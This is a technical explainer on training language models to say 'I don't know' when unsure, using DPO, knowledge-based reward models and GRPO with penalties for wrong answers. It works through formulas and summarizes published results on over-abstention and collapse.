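loss = −log σ(β × [(log π(y⁺|x) − log π₀(y⁺|x)) − (log π(y⁻|x) − log π₀(y⁻|x))])

Here x is the question, y⁺ the preferred reply and y⁻ the rejected one. The model in training gives reply y the probability π(y|x), and the reference model, a frozen copy from before this stage, gives it π₀(y|x). The function σ(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−z) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and log is the natural logarithm. The constant β, often 0.1, sets how far the probabilities must move to reduce the loss by a given amount. The expression inside σ is the margin, which measures how much the probability of the preferred reply has risen relative to that of the rejected one since this stage began.

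The table uses β = 0.1 and a preference pair that ranks "I don't know" above a wrong date. It gives the values before training and after two possible training runs.

| State | Log-probability of "I don't know" | Log-probability of the wrong date | Margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | −12 | −4 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Abstention rises | −6 | −7 | 0.9 | 0.341 |
| Both fall | −15 | −16 | 0.9 | 0.341 |

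In the second row, "I don't know" has gained 6 and the wrong date has lost 3, so the margin is 0.1 × (6 + 3) = 0.9. The loss falls from −log 0.5 = 0.693 to −log 0.711 = 0.341. The probability of "I don't know" rises from 0.0006% to 0.25%, and the probability of the wrong date falls from 1.8% to 0.09%. These probabilities are small because each is for one exact wording, and the model can word its reply in many ways.

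The loss rewards a change from the reference model, so a positive margin doesn't guarantee that the preferred reply is now more likely than the rejected one. In this example, the margin has to reach 0.8 before abstention becomes more likely than the wrong date. A model that almost never abstains needs a larger margin, which is a good reason to fine-tune it on some abstentions first, as Cheng and colleagues did.

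### When both replies become less likely

The last row of the table has the same loss as the second, although "I don't know" is now less likely than before training. The lost probability has gone to other replies, which may include other wrong dates. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) uses the term **likelihood displacement** for cases where the preferred reply becomes less likely while the loss keeps falling. According to *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), DPO gives no direct signal about replies that appear in no pair. A pair that makes "3 July" less likely may therefore leave the probability of "15 June" unchanged.

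*DPO-Shift* (2025) reports the effect on test data as well as training data, and links it to pairs whose replies are similar in meaning. If that is right, a pair of two dates is riskier than a pair of a date and "I don't know". Borderline pairs, which contain a correct answer and a wrong one, would then be most at risk.

Cheng and colleagues had a related problem when they trained with the DPO loss alone, because their model sometimes failed to produce its abstention sentence accurately. Correct answers and abstentions on unknown questions together made up 66% of its replies on TriviaQA, about the same as with prompting alone. Adding the ordinary fine-tuning loss on the preferred reply, with a weight of only 0.01, raised this to 78%. Part of the gain may come from the grading, because the researchers recognized abstentions by their exact wording. When they labeled a question as known if at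 least half the sampled answers were correct, the model produced the sentence reliably, and the extra loss lowered the result from 74% to 72%.

*Divide-Then-Align* (2025), which trains models that answer from retrieved documents to abstain, also adds a fine-tuning loss, because DPO mostly lowered the probability of the rejected replies and did less to raise that of the preferred ones. The training loss alone won't reveal displacement, but a developer can detect it by recording the log-probabilities of both replies during training, on pairs the model isn't trained on.

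### A reward model built from the model's own knowledge

Xu and colleagues used their pairs to train a reward model, which reads a question and a reply and outputs a single score. They call the method reinforcement learning from knowledge feedback (RLKF), because the preferences come from checking what the model knows rather than from human judges. The reward model started as a copy of Llama 2 Chat 7B, the model they wanted to improve. They trained it on general comparisons of helpfulness, then on the knowledge pairs, with the loss

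loss = −log σ(score of preferred reply − score of rejected reply)

They then trained the model on these scores with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm, and penalized it for moving too far from the original model.

The next table gives the three rates, calculated from the published results. The fine-tuned model was trained on the preferred replies to 10,000 arithmetic questions. GSM8K is a set of grade-school math word problems.

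| Test | Model | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | L = 1 | L = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Original | 36% | 59% | 5% | −23 | −142 |
| | Fine-tuned | 52% | 38% | 10% | 15 | −61 |
| | RLKF | 32% | 12% | 56% | 20 | −4 |
| GSM8K | Original | 25% | 74% | 2% | −49 | −197 |
| | Fine-tuned | 5% | 16% | 80% | −11 | −42 |
| | RLKF | 17% | 40% | 43% | −23 | −104 |
| TriviaQA | Original | 59% | 39% | 2% | 20 | −58 |
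| | RLKF | 50% | 18% | 32% | 32 | −4 |

The TriviaQA result is good, and it is the most relevant to factual questions. RLKF removed about 21 errors per 100 questions but also lost 9 correct answers. On arithmetic, fine-tuning gave far more correct answers, probably because its targets also taught the model some arithmetic. Fine-tuning also has the higher Rely score, a measure that Xu and colleagues introduced, but RLKF is better at both penalties in the table.

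Xu and colleagues present GSM8K as evidence that RLKF generalizes better than fine-tuning, since the fine-tuned model abstained on most of the problems. The comparison is uneven because the RLKF model was trained on GSM8K questions, though without their answers, while the fine-tuned model was trained only on arithmetic. For the GSM8K pairs, the researchers preferred an answer if more than half of the samples agreed and an abstention if fewer did. Even with the GSM8K training, RLKF scores below a model that never answers. Without any training, sampling ten answers and abstaining when they disagree did much better, getting 20% right and 23% wrong, but it needs ten times the computation for every question.

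In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) reran RLKF on newer models and tested them on four sets of factual questions without retrieved documents. On average, RLKF took Llama 3.1 8B from 32% correct and 53% wrong to 25% correct and 35% wrong. This was slightly better than R-Tuning, the fine-tuning method, which gave 20% correct and 34% wrong. R-Tuning did better on Qwen2.5 7B, with 10% correct and 11% wrong, compared with 17% correct and 39% wrong for RLKF. All four trained models would have scored higher at L = 1 by never answering.

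### Reward models that misjudge unfamiliar questions

Tests of the reward model help explain RLKF's weak result on GSM8K. On GSM8K questions that Llama 2 couldn't answer, a reward model trained only on helpfulness data and arithmetic pairs chose the right reply from a pair 42% of the time, which is worse than chance. On questions Llama 2 could answer, it chose correctly 92% of the time, so it seems to have favoured answers whether or not Llama 2 could answer the question. Adding the GSM8K pairs to the training data raised the reward model's accuracy to 65% on questions Llama 2 couldn't answer, but lowered it to 71% on those it could.

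A reward model can't check an answer that depends on a fact it lacks. *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* argues that overly high scores do more harm than overly low ones, because they reward the language model for inventing facts. In its experiments, the standard reward model, based on Llama 2 7B, learned from replies written by GPT-3.5. Many of these replies contained facts that the reward model lacked, so it learned to give high scores to unfamiliar claims.

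The remedy was to train the reward model on replies from Llama 2 7B itself. Those replies are mostly wrong on unfamiliar subjects, so the reward model learns to give unfamiliar claims low scores. Kang and colleagues used this cautious reward model and a standard one to train models to write biographies and plot summaries. The share of true facts was higher with the cautious reward model, at 64% versus 53% for biographies and 80% versus 54% for plot summaries. The number of true facts was about the same, so the cautious reward model mainly removed false ones. RLKF also takes its preference pairs from the model it trains, but its reward model was still trained on general helpfulness data from elsewhere.

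### DPO and best-of-ten against fine-tuning

Cheng and colleagues ran the clearest comparison of preference training with fine-tuning, using Llama 2 Chat 7B. They fine-tuned the model on half of their relabelled questions, then sampled replies to the other half to build preference pairs for DPO. They also trained a reward model on such pairs and used it for best-of-ten sampling, where the model writes ten replies and the reward model picks one. The baseline used fine-tuning only. All training questions came from TriviaQA. The out-of-domain test used Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches.

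| Method | TriviaQA: correct | TriviaQA: abstained, unknown | TriviaQA: sum | Natural Questions: correct | Natural Questions: abstained, unknown | Natural Questions: sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 29% | 46% | 75% | 16% | 54% | 70% |
| DPO | 39% | 39% | 78% | 21% | 46% | 67% |
| Best-of-ten | 38% | 41% | 79% | 21% | 47% | 68% |
| Never answering | 0% | 55% | 55% | 0% | 75% | 75% |

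DPO recovered about 11 correct answers per 100 TriviaQA questions, which is useful where over-abstention is a problem. However, the model also answered more questions labelled unknown, up from 9% to 16% of all questions. On Natural Questions, where the model knows less, the losses from answering more often outweighed the gains, and fine-tuning had the higher sum. Much of DPO's effect may therefore come from making the model more willing to answer, not better at choosing which questions to answer. The published comparison also omits the half-trained model that DPO started from, so it doesn't isolate what the preference pairs added.

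### The balance of the pairs

A stock phrase such as "I don't know" fits any question, so the model can reduce its loss by making the phrase more or less likely everywhere. If the model can't tell questions apart, and 80% of the pairs prefer an abstention while 20% prefer an answer, the average DPO loss is lowest when σ(margin) = 0.8, which is a margin of 1.39 in favour of abstention. With β = 0.1, this is a change of 13.9 in log-probability, so abstention becomes about a million times more likely relative to an answer, on every question. With a 60/40 split, it becomes about 58 times more likely. Short training runs usually stop well before this point, but they still push the model toward abstention. An even split removes this effect, and varied wording makes it harder for the model to reduce its loss through a single phrase. Xu and colleagues drew an abstention from 50 different sentences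 when the model had produced none of its own.

DPO can exploit length in much the same way. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025), the more factual reply in a pair was often the shorter one, and the model trained with DPO gave much shorter answers. The paper's remedy was to use only pairs whose lengths differed by at most 10%. That won't work for abstentions, which are nearly always shorter than answers, so the training set needs enough pairs in which the shorter reply is the rejected one.

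Preference training can also make a model more likely to answer. Vasisht, Kaur and Pruthi (2024), in *Knowledge Graph Guided Evaluation of Abstention Techniques*, trained models to decline questions about an assigned harmless concept, such as rivers, while still answering questions about related concepts, such as oceans. The table compares fine-tuning alone with fine-tuning followed by DPO.

| Model | Declined the assigned concept | Answered related concepts |
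|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 86% → 74% | 71% → 85% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 90% → 49% | 59% → 90% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 82% → 70% | 70% → 76% |
| Mistral 7B | 88% → 59% | 78% → 90% |

DPO made all four models answer more often, both when they should have and when they shouldn't have. In two thirds of the pairs, the preferred response was an answer, which may explain part of the shift. The result shows that adding DPO after fine-tuning can undo much of the abstention that fine-tuning taught. It doesn't show whether DPO helps a model recognize missing facts, because the test concerns assigned subjects, which the models know plenty about.

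In an extreme case, none of the preferred replies is an abstention. For TriviaQA, *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) used the training answer as the preferred reply and an empty reply as the rejected one. A model trained on such pairs learns only that answering is better than not answering. Across several tasks, DPO made Qwen3-4B's confidence less accurate, while fine-tuning on the same data left it well calibrated.

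### Pairs that go out of date

DPO usually trains on pairs that the developer collected beforehand. As the model changes, it stops giving some of the wrong answers in those pairs and may start giving others. The developer can instead build new pairs after each round of training from replies sampled from the updated model. Wei and colleagues compared the two approaches on Llama 3.1 8B, which answered using retrieved documents. The table gives averages over four tests.

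| Training | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | L = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38% | 54% | 8% | −16 |
| DPO, fixed pairs | 41% | 51% | 8% | −10 |
| Fresh pairs, round 1 | 44% | 49% | 7% | −4 |
| Fresh pairs, round 2 | 46% | 46% | 9% | 0 |
| Fresh pairs, round 3 | 44% | 32% | 24% | 13 |
| Fresh pairs, round 4 | 41% | 43% | 16% | −2 |
| Online reinforcement learning | 44% | 19% | 37% | 26 |

With fixed pairs, the model abstained no more often than before. Three rounds with fresh pairs cut wrong answers by more than a third, but a fourth round lost much of that gain. Wei and colleagues suggest that repeated offline training balances exploration and exploitation poorly, though they don't test this. Several rounds may also involve more training than a single run, so fresh pairs may not explain the whole improvement. Developers using this method should test the model after every round and keep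 the best version. Online reinforcement learning, which always trains on fresh replies, gave as many correct answers as the third round and far fewer wrong ones.

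## Reinforcement learning with a reward for abstaining

Online reinforcement learning needs no labels or preference pairs prepared in advance, because a grader scores the replies the model writes during training. The developer can include the penalty L directly in a ternary reward, which is 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −L for a wrong answer. The more common binary reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for either an abstention or a wrong answer.

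### How GRPO turns scores into training

Most of this work uses **group relative policy optimization (GRPO)**, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. PPO, the older algorithm behind RLKF, trains a second network to predict how well a reply should score, and reinforces replies that beat the prediction. GRPO instead has the model write several replies to each question and compares them with one another. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that this saves the memory the second network would need. Each reply gets an advantage:

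advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training raises the probability of tokens in replies with a positive advantage and lowers it for tokens in the other replies. To keep the steps small, it removes the incentive to move a token's probability more than about 20% in a single update and penalizes the model for drifting from its starting point.

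Suppose a model answers the question about Kalai's birthday eight times, giving six wrong dates and abstaining twice. A binary reward gives every reply zero, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from these replies. A ternary reward with L = 1 gives each wrong date −1 and each abstention 0, so the mean is −0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each abstention then has an advantage of 0.75 ÷ 0.43 = +1.73, and each wrong date has −0.58. The table also shows a second group, in which one reply is correct.

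| Group of eight | Reward | Correct | Abstention | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 wrong, 2 abstentions | Binary | – | 0 | 0 |
| | Ternary | – | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 1 correct, 2 abstentions, 5 wrong | Binary | +2.65 | −0.38 | −0.38 |
| | Ternary | +2.12 | +0.71 | −0.71 |

With a binary reward, an abstention never has a positive advantage. Its advantage is negative in every group that contains a correct reply, so the model gradually stops abstaining. With a ternary reward, an abstention has a positive advantage whenever the group's mean reward is below zero, which happens when the share of correct replies among the answers is below the answer threshold, L ÷ (1 + L). GRPO therefore applies the threshold to the current model each time a question comes up, so the labels can't become outdated.

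Dividing by the standard deviation can discourage a model from abstaining when it should, if L is large. At L = 9 the threshold is 90%, so a model that is right 85% of the time on a question should abstain. Suppose its group has seven answers and one abstention. In about a third of such groups all seven answers are correct, and the abstention gets −2.65 after the division. If one answer is wrong, the abstention gets only +0.11, because the score of −9 also makes the standard deviation much larger. The average over all such groups is about −0.7, so training discourages abstaining. Without the division the average is about +0.4, so training encourages it. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, also note that the division moves the threshold, and they leave the division out. At L = 1 the problem disappears, because a correct and a wrong answer are equally far from zero.

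### Results on factual questions

Wei and colleagues used GRPO with the L = 1 reward and called the method TruthRL. They trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on CRAG, a set of factual questions with up to 50 web pages for each. They tested the models on CRAG, Natural Questions, HotpotQA and MuSiQue, the last two of which require combining several facts. They prompted the models to say "I don't know" if uncertain, and used Llama 3.3 70B to grade the replies. The table gives averages over the four tests, with rates calculated from the published results.

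| Setting | Training | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | L = 1 | L = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, no documents | None | 32% | 53% | 15% | −21 | −127 |
| | Binary | 37% | 63% | 0% | −27 | −153 |
| | Ternary | 31% | 21% | 48% | 10 | −31 |
| Qwen, no documents | None | 23% | 61% | 16% | −39 | −162 |
| | Binary | 29% | 71% | 1% | −42 | −183 |
| | Ternary | 19% | 13% | 68% | 6 | −20 |
| Llama, with documents | None | 38% | 54% | 8% | −16 | −124 |
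| | Binary | 52% | 48% | 0% | 5 | −91 |
| | Ternary | 44% | 19% | 37% | 26 | −12 |
| Qwen, with documents | None | 39% | 46% | 15% | −8 | −101 |
| | Binary | 48% | 50% | 2% | −2 | −103 |
| | Ternary | 38% | 15% | 48% | 23 | −6 |

The binary reward gave the most correct answers and almost eliminated abstention, as expected from the worked groups. The ternary reward gave 32 to 48 fewer errors per 100 questions and at most 4 fewer correct answers. Without documents, the TruthRL version of Qwen answered nearly twice as many questions correctly as the R-Tuning version, with only slightly more errors. The TruthRL version of Llama abstained on 84.5% of the CRAG questions that almost no method could answer.

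The averages don't show that both models scored slightly below zero on MuSiQue, the hardest of the four datasets, at L = 1 even with documents. They would have scored higher there by never answering. At L = 3, every average in the table is negative. This is expected because the reward was designed for L = 1, but it means a developer who uses a higher penalty can't reuse the reward unchanged.

Wei and colleagues also changed the reward for abstaining while keeping the rewards for correct and wrong answers at 1 and −1. A reward of r for abstaining is equivalent to L = (1 + r) ÷ (1 − r). These are the results for Llama on CRAG with documents.

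| Reward for abstaining | Equivalent L | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | L = 1 | L = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.33 | 58% | 27% | 15% | 31 | −23 |
| 0 | 1 | 57% | 19% | 24% | 37 | −2 |
| +0.5 | 3 | 50% | 16% | 34% | 35 | 3 |

They conclude that zero is the best choice, but they judge all three models by the L = 1 score, which favours the L = 1 reward. By the L = 3 score, the model trained with the L = 3 reward ranks first.

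Adding labels to the reward didn't help. In one variant, Wei and colleagues sampled 256 replies to each question before training. If none was correct, they gave a reward of 1 for abstaining and −1 for anything else. The average L = 1 score with documents fell from 26 to 23. They attribute the drop to the labels, which stay fixed while what the model knows changes during training.

The choice of grader mattered far more. When a rule-based grader replaced the language-model grader, the trained model answered almost no CRAG questions correctly, got 4% wrong, and abstained on the rest. A strict grader rejects some correct answers, which makes answering look riskier than it is. If a model is right 60% of the time and the grader rejects 30% of its correct answers, its measured accuracy is 42%, and at L = 1 it learns to abstain.

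TruthRL also helped larger models, though less. Llama 3.3 70B with documents went from about 29% wrong to 21% and kept its 51% correct.

*Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared TruthRL with the same models before training. It withheld the original models' answers with the highest semantic entropy, so that both methods answered the same number of questions. About 84% of the questions each method declined were ones the original model had got wrong. TruthRL still made fewer errors, because training had also improved its answers. This suggests that its advantage over a good confidence measure comes mainly from better answers rather than better decisions about when to abstain. However, TruthRL needs only one sample per question, while semantic entropy needs several.

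### Training at different penalties

Mohamadi and colleagues tested a wider range of penalties with a method they call Reinforced Hesitation. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on puzzles about an island where knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. The model reads statements by five to seven inhabitants and must work out who is which. They did six training runs with values of L from 0 to 20, using a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

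The model trained at L = 0 solved 84% of the test puzzles and got 16% wrong, while the one trained at L = 5 solved 66% and got about 0.6% wrong. The second model scores higher when the test penalty L is above about 1.2. The best model for each test penalty was generally one trained at a similar, though not always identical, penalty.

Higher penalties made training less stable. At L = 10, the model abstained on about 90% of easy puzzles by step 80. By step 300, it abstained on about 10% of easy puzzles and still on over 95% of hard ones. At L = 20, it learned to abstain on everything. Che and colleagues attribute this failure to the training algorithm.

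A model can solve any of these puzzles by reasoning long enough, which is not true of questions about facts. The researchers cut replies off at 4,096 tokens and penalized an unfinished reply by 1.5 times L. Before training, about 90% of replies to hard puzzles hit that limit. Some of the abstention on hard puzzles may therefore come from the model learning to finish within the limit, since saying "I don't know" takes few tokens.

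Mohamadi and colleagues also used abstentions to decide when to ask another model. A puzzle went first to the model trained at L = 10. If that model abstained, the puzzle went to the one trained at L = 5, and so on down to L = 0. This chain solved 88% of the puzzles with an average of 2.2 queries, but got 11.5% wrong. When scored with a penalty of L = 1 for each wrong answer, it gets 77, better than any single model's score above. With a penalty of L = 3 it gets 54, while the L = 5 model alone gets 64. A developer who penalizes wrong answers heavily should therefore leave the less cautious models out of the chain.

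Asking the same model again after it abstains can also work. The model trained at L = 1 solved 77.5% of puzzles on the first attempt and 92.5% when the researchers repeated each question up to 64 times until it answered, though errors rose to about 7%. A new attempt may find reasoning that the first one missed, but it can't supply a fact the model never learned, such as Kalai's birthday. Repeating that question until the model gives a date would usually produce a guess.

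### When the reward switches abstention on or off

In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) found a much sharper response to the reward. They trained Granite 3.3 2B and Qwen3 4B on multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams, with "I don't know" as a fifth option. A correct answer earned 1 and a wrong one −1. The results appear as correct / wrong / abstained.

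| Reward for abstaining | Answer threshold | Granite 2B | Qwen 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49 / 51 / 0% | 61 / 39 / 0% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46 / 46 / 7% | 60 / 33 / 7% |
| 0 | 50% | 15 / 6 / 78% | 56 / 27 / 16% |
| +0.3 | 65% | 0 / 0 / 100% | 48 / 10 / 41% |

Jha and colleagues attribute the difference to model size, but a simpler explanation may be how each model's starting accuracy compared with the thresholds. Before training, and without the fifth option, Granite got 47% of the questions right. If a model with that accuracy has no way to separate its correct answers from its wrong ones, it should answer every question when the threshold is below 47% and none when it is above. Granite came close to doing this. Qwen started at 67.5%, above all four thresholds, and never abstained on more than 41% of the questions.

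The gains are less certain than the trend. The test had about 100 questions, so a rate near 50% could be off by 10 points either way. Untrained Qwen with the fifth option got 65% right and 27% wrong, a score of 38 at L = 1. After training with the L = 1 reward, it scored 29. Only the +0.3 run beat the untrained model when both were scored at the penalty used to train that run.

### When the model never writes "I don't know"

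On Hendrycks MATH, a set of open-ended mathematics problems, untrained Granite abstained about 0.03% of the time, even though the prompt invited it to. If that rate applied to every problem, only about one group of eight in 400 would contain an abstention for the reward to reinforce. On the medical questions, which listed "I don't know" as an option, the untrained rate was 6.6%, so about 40% of groups would contain an abstention.

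After training on MATH with a reward of −0.25 for abstaining, Granite still never abstained. Jha and colleagues attribute this to a lack of abstentions to reinforce. That is plausible, but this reward favours abstaining only when the model's chance of being right is below 37.5%, so a higher reward would have been a clearer test.

Supervised fine-tuning on some abstentions can solve the problem, because the model then writes "I don't know" often enough for the reward to affect how it learns. Jha and colleagues tried two versions of this fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. One replaced a random 30% of the answers with abstentions. The other followed R-Tuning's rule and replaced the answers to all the questions the model got wrong, which were about 60% of the total.

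| Training on MATH | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46% | 54% | 0% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 66% | 34% | 0% |
| Random abstentions first | 35% | 26% | 39% |
| R-Tuning first | 21% | 34% | 44% |

Both versions taught the model to abstain, but it learned to solve far fewer problems than the model that never abstained. The model that never abstained also has the best score at any L below about 4. The random labels did better than the ones based on the model's own errors, probably because they included half as many abstentions. Jha and colleagues suggest trying an even smaller share of abstentions, between 10% and 20%.

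Fine-tuning before reinforcement learning can affect how often a model abstains more than the reward does. With a reward of zero for abstaining, Granite abstained on 78% of the medical questions without fine-tuning first, 73% after the random version and 7% after R-Tuning. This may help explain why Zhang, Wang and colleagues found that retraining TruthRL with different abstention rewards hardly changed how often it answered, while Jha and colleagues could move Granite's abstention rate from one extreme to the other.

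An explicit cue in the prompt to say "I don't know" can sometimes replace the supervised examples. *REIN* (2026) starts GRPO with this cue, then removes it but keeps the reward for abstaining. Training without the cue should also reduce the model's dependence on it, the weakness that Wang and colleagues found in their own model.

### Changing the signal

*TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) makes the signal for abstaining depend more strongly on how hard the question is. It calculates the usual advantages with L = 1, then adds 1 − 2q to the advantage of each abstention, where q is the share of answers in the group that are correct. In the second worked group, q is 1/6, so the advantage of abstaining rises from 0.71 to 1.37.

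Pan and colleagues add this term after the normalization because adding it before would weaken the signal from the rare correct replies to hard questions. If the reward for abstaining in that group were 1 − 2q instead of 0, the group's mean and standard deviation would also change, and the advantage of the one correct reply would fall from 2.12 to 1.54. When they tried adding the term before the normalization, accuracy fell by 0.76 points.

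Like the ordinary advantage of abstaining, the added term is positive when wrong answers outnumber correct ones and negative when the reverse is true. TIAR therefore strengthens the signal without moving the 50% threshold. It improved slightly on TruthRL. With Llama 3.1 8B, TIAR had the better abstention score on 17 of 31 test sets, from a single training run, and average accuracy was practically the same (72.6% and 72.7%).

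In *Abstain-R1* (2026), Zhai, Liang and Kang reward the explanation that comes with an abstention. They trained Qwen2.5 3B on mathematics problems, about 30% of which lacked information needed to solve them. On those problems, saying "I don't know" earned a reward of 0.3, and correctly naming what was missing earned another 0.7. On solvable problems, a correct answer earned 1, a wrong one 0 and an abstention −1.

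After training, the model abstained on 68% of unanswerable test questions, up from 9%, and correctly explained the problem on 55%. It also said "I don't know" to 20% of answerable questions, compared with 19% before. Removing the −1 penalty raised that rate to 36%. Without supervised examples first, the model still abstained on 65% of unanswerable questions but gave a correct explanation on only 8.5%. It already abstained often enough for the reward to work, but it had to learn the explanations from examples.

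This reward doesn't train a model to detect gaps in its knowledge. On a solvable problem, a wrong answer always gets a higher reward than an abstention, so a model that can tell the problem is solvable maximizes its reward by guessing, however unlikely the guess is to be right. To train a model to abstain when it lacks a fact, the reward has to penalize wrong answers.

### Choosing the reward and the starting model

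The simplest choice is the ternary reward, with L set according to the intended use. If the software requires a reward of −1 for errors, the reward for abstaining should be (L − 1) ÷ (L + 1), which is 0.5 for L = 3. For values of L well above 1, the developer should turn off the division by the standard deviation.

Bottman and Oblomkov found that they could predict fairly well whether a model keeps answering by comparing the answer threshold with the model's success rate on the training questions. They ran seven sets of experiments, one of them on abstention in grade-school mathematics. In every run where the initial success rate was above the threshold, the model was still answering at the end. The same was true of some runs that started slightly below the threshold, because training improved the answers quickly enough.

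Starting at L = 3, where the threshold is 75%, is therefore risky for a model that gets 60% of the training questions right. The developer can use a stronger model, add easier questions, or begin with a smaller L and raise it once the success rate is above the final threshold. Bottman and Oblomkov tested such a schedule on logic problems. It worked in all three runs, but they did not test it on abstention.

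The developer should also sample a few hundred groups before training and count how many contain an abstention. If hardly any do, the easiest remedy is a prompt that invites abstention, and the next easiest is fine-tuning on data that includes a small share of abstentions.

Because models respond so differently to the same reward, the developer should try at least three reward values around the calculated one and compare the results on fresh questions at the intended L. Each reward value needs its own training run. If different users need different values of L, rewarding accurate stated confidence may be more practical, since the developer can then set the cut-off after training.

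## When the model learns to abstain on everything, and how to prevent it

Mohamadi and colleagues' model learned to abstain on every puzzle at L = 20. A developer who watches only the average reward can easily miss this failure. Suppose that L = 4.5 and the model has a 23% chance of being right on each of 80 training questions and a 95% chance on each of the other 20. Answering everything scores about −2.4 points per question, and never answering scores 0. The best policy answers only the 20 easy questions and averages about +0.15 over the whole set. A model that goes from answering everything to answering nothing therefore achieves about 94% of the possible improvement in score, while its coverage falls from 100% to 0%.

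*KARL* calls this the "abstention trap" and shows it in Llama 3.1 8B, trained on Natural Questions with the L = 1 reward. With batches of 64 questions, the model soon abstained on all of them. With batches of 128 and 256, it lost accuracy early on but didn't collapse completely.

Even a small reward for abstaining can lead a model to abstain on almost every question. *To Answer or to Abstain* describes training Qwen2.5 7B to answer questions with a search tool, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and 0.05 for abstaining. The model should have answered whenever its chance of being right was above 5%, but it abstained on 99.9% of test questions. When trained with no reward for abstaining, the same model got 49% of them right.

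### Why the model gets stuck

Che and colleagues explained the mechanism in August 2026. They treat the decision to answer separately from the content of the answer, and let the chance of answering depend on a single number, v:

P = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−v)

The model answers 99.3% of the time at v = 5, half the time at v = 0 and 0.7% of the time at v = −5. Two forces change v during training. The reward pushes it up if answering earns points on average and down if answering loses them. The KL penalty, a standard cost for moving away from the original model's probabilities, pulls v back towards its original value v₀. If m is the average score from answering and β is the strength of the penalty, then

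push on v = P × (1 − P) × [m − β × (v − v₀)]

The factor P × (1 − P) scales the effects of both the reward and the KL penalty. It is 0.25 when the model answers half the time, about 0.01 when it answers 1% of the time, and about 0.001 at 0.1%. So when the model abstains on almost every question, neither the reward nor the KL penalty has much effect in getting it to answer again.

The KL penalty for total abstention is also small. For a model that originally answers 88% of questions, it is β × ln(1 ÷ 0.12), or about 0.02 points per question at β = 0.01. In the example above, the model gains 2.4 points per question by abstaining on everything.

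The sampled replies show the same problem. If the model answers 0.1% of the time, 99.2% of groups of eight replies contain only abstentions. Every reply in such a group scores 0, so the model learns nothing from that group.

In this analysis, a collapse needs three conditions, and removing any one prevents it:

- Answering every training question loses points on average, because the average chance of being right is below the answer threshold.
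- Questions share the parameters that decide whether to answer, and those parameters read a confidence signal with a limited range. Errors on hard questions then lower v for easy questions too. If each question had its own v, the easy ones would keep their answers.
- Abstention is a reply the model can choose during training, as opposed to a cut-off that the developer applies afterwards.

Under these conditions, the average loss shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/t, where t is training time, so the loss curve looks smooth and reassuring. The model can eventually learn to separate the easy questions and start answering them again, but the time this takes grows exponentially with the separation it needs. In one simulation at L = 4.5, the model still answered nothing after 10,000 steps, although the best policy would have answered 47% of questions. At L = 1 in the same simulation, the average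 chance of being right was above the threshold, and the model did not collapse.

### How the threshold becomes one half

GRPO adds another problem when answers become rare. Suppose the model samples a group of eight replies, and one gives an answer while the other seven abstain. The table gives the advantage of that answer.

| The one answer | Reward | Group mean | Standard deviation | Advantage |
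|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 | 0.13 | 0.33 | +2.65 |
| Wrong, L = 1 | −1 | −0.13 | 0.33 | −2.65 |
| Wrong, L = 4.5 | −4.5 | −0.56 | 1.49 | −2.65 |
| Wrong, L = 9 | −9 | −1.13 | 2.98 | −2.65 |

A larger penalty increases the standard deviation by the same factor, so dividing by the standard deviation cancels it. For a group of G replies, the advantage is +√(G − 1) for a correct answer and −√(G − 1) for a wrong one, whatever the penalty. With a chance p of being right, the average advantage is (2p − 1) × √(G − 1), which is positive when p is above one half, instead of above the intended threshold of L ÷ (1 + L).

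At L = 4.5 the threshold should be 82%, so the model should abstain on a question with p = 0.7. Instead, training pushes it towards answering when answers are rare and towards abstaining when they are common. Its answer rate on such questions settles on the order of 1/G, where G is the group size.

Zhang and colleagues found a pattern that may have this cause when they compared TruthRL with semantic entropy. They trained Llama 3.1 8B with abstention rewards equivalent to L = 3, L = 1 and L = 1/3. The model answered 46%, 43% and 38% of PopQA questions, respectively, so the highest penalty produced the most answers. These rates are too high for the one-answer case to be typical, but they suggest that the penalty had lost much of its influence.

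The division has a similar effect in groups with no correct answer. If fifteen replies are wrong and score 0, and one abstains and scores 0.05, the abstention has an advantage of 3.87, the same as if it had scored 1. This probably helps explain why such a small reward made the search model stop answering.

### The experiments on language models

Che and colleagues tested their analysis on Qwen2.5-1.5B with questions from TriviaQA and PopQA. The model's accuracy was 15% to 35% on each of the hard questions, which made up 80% of the training set, and at least 90% on each of the rest. The penalty was L = 4.5. They restricted the first token to two choices, answer or abstain, so they could read the exact probability of answering. They used a version of reinforcement learning that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so the division can't have caused the results.

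On 500 easy questions that were not in the training set, the median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 within ten steps in all three runs. By step 8,000 it was below 0.00002. The model still had the answers. When forced to answer, it was right 94% to 97% of the time.

Three control runs showed that errors on the hard questions had taught the model to abstain on the easy ones. These runs used the same questions and random numbers as the main runs, but the researchers switched off the reward signal from the hard questions and kept the KL penalty on those questions. The median probability of answering the easy questions stayed at 1.000 in all three. At the end of the main runs, the reward gradient was 0 and the gradient of the KL penalty was below 2 × 10⁻¹⁰. In a control run at the same step, the reward gradient was 108.

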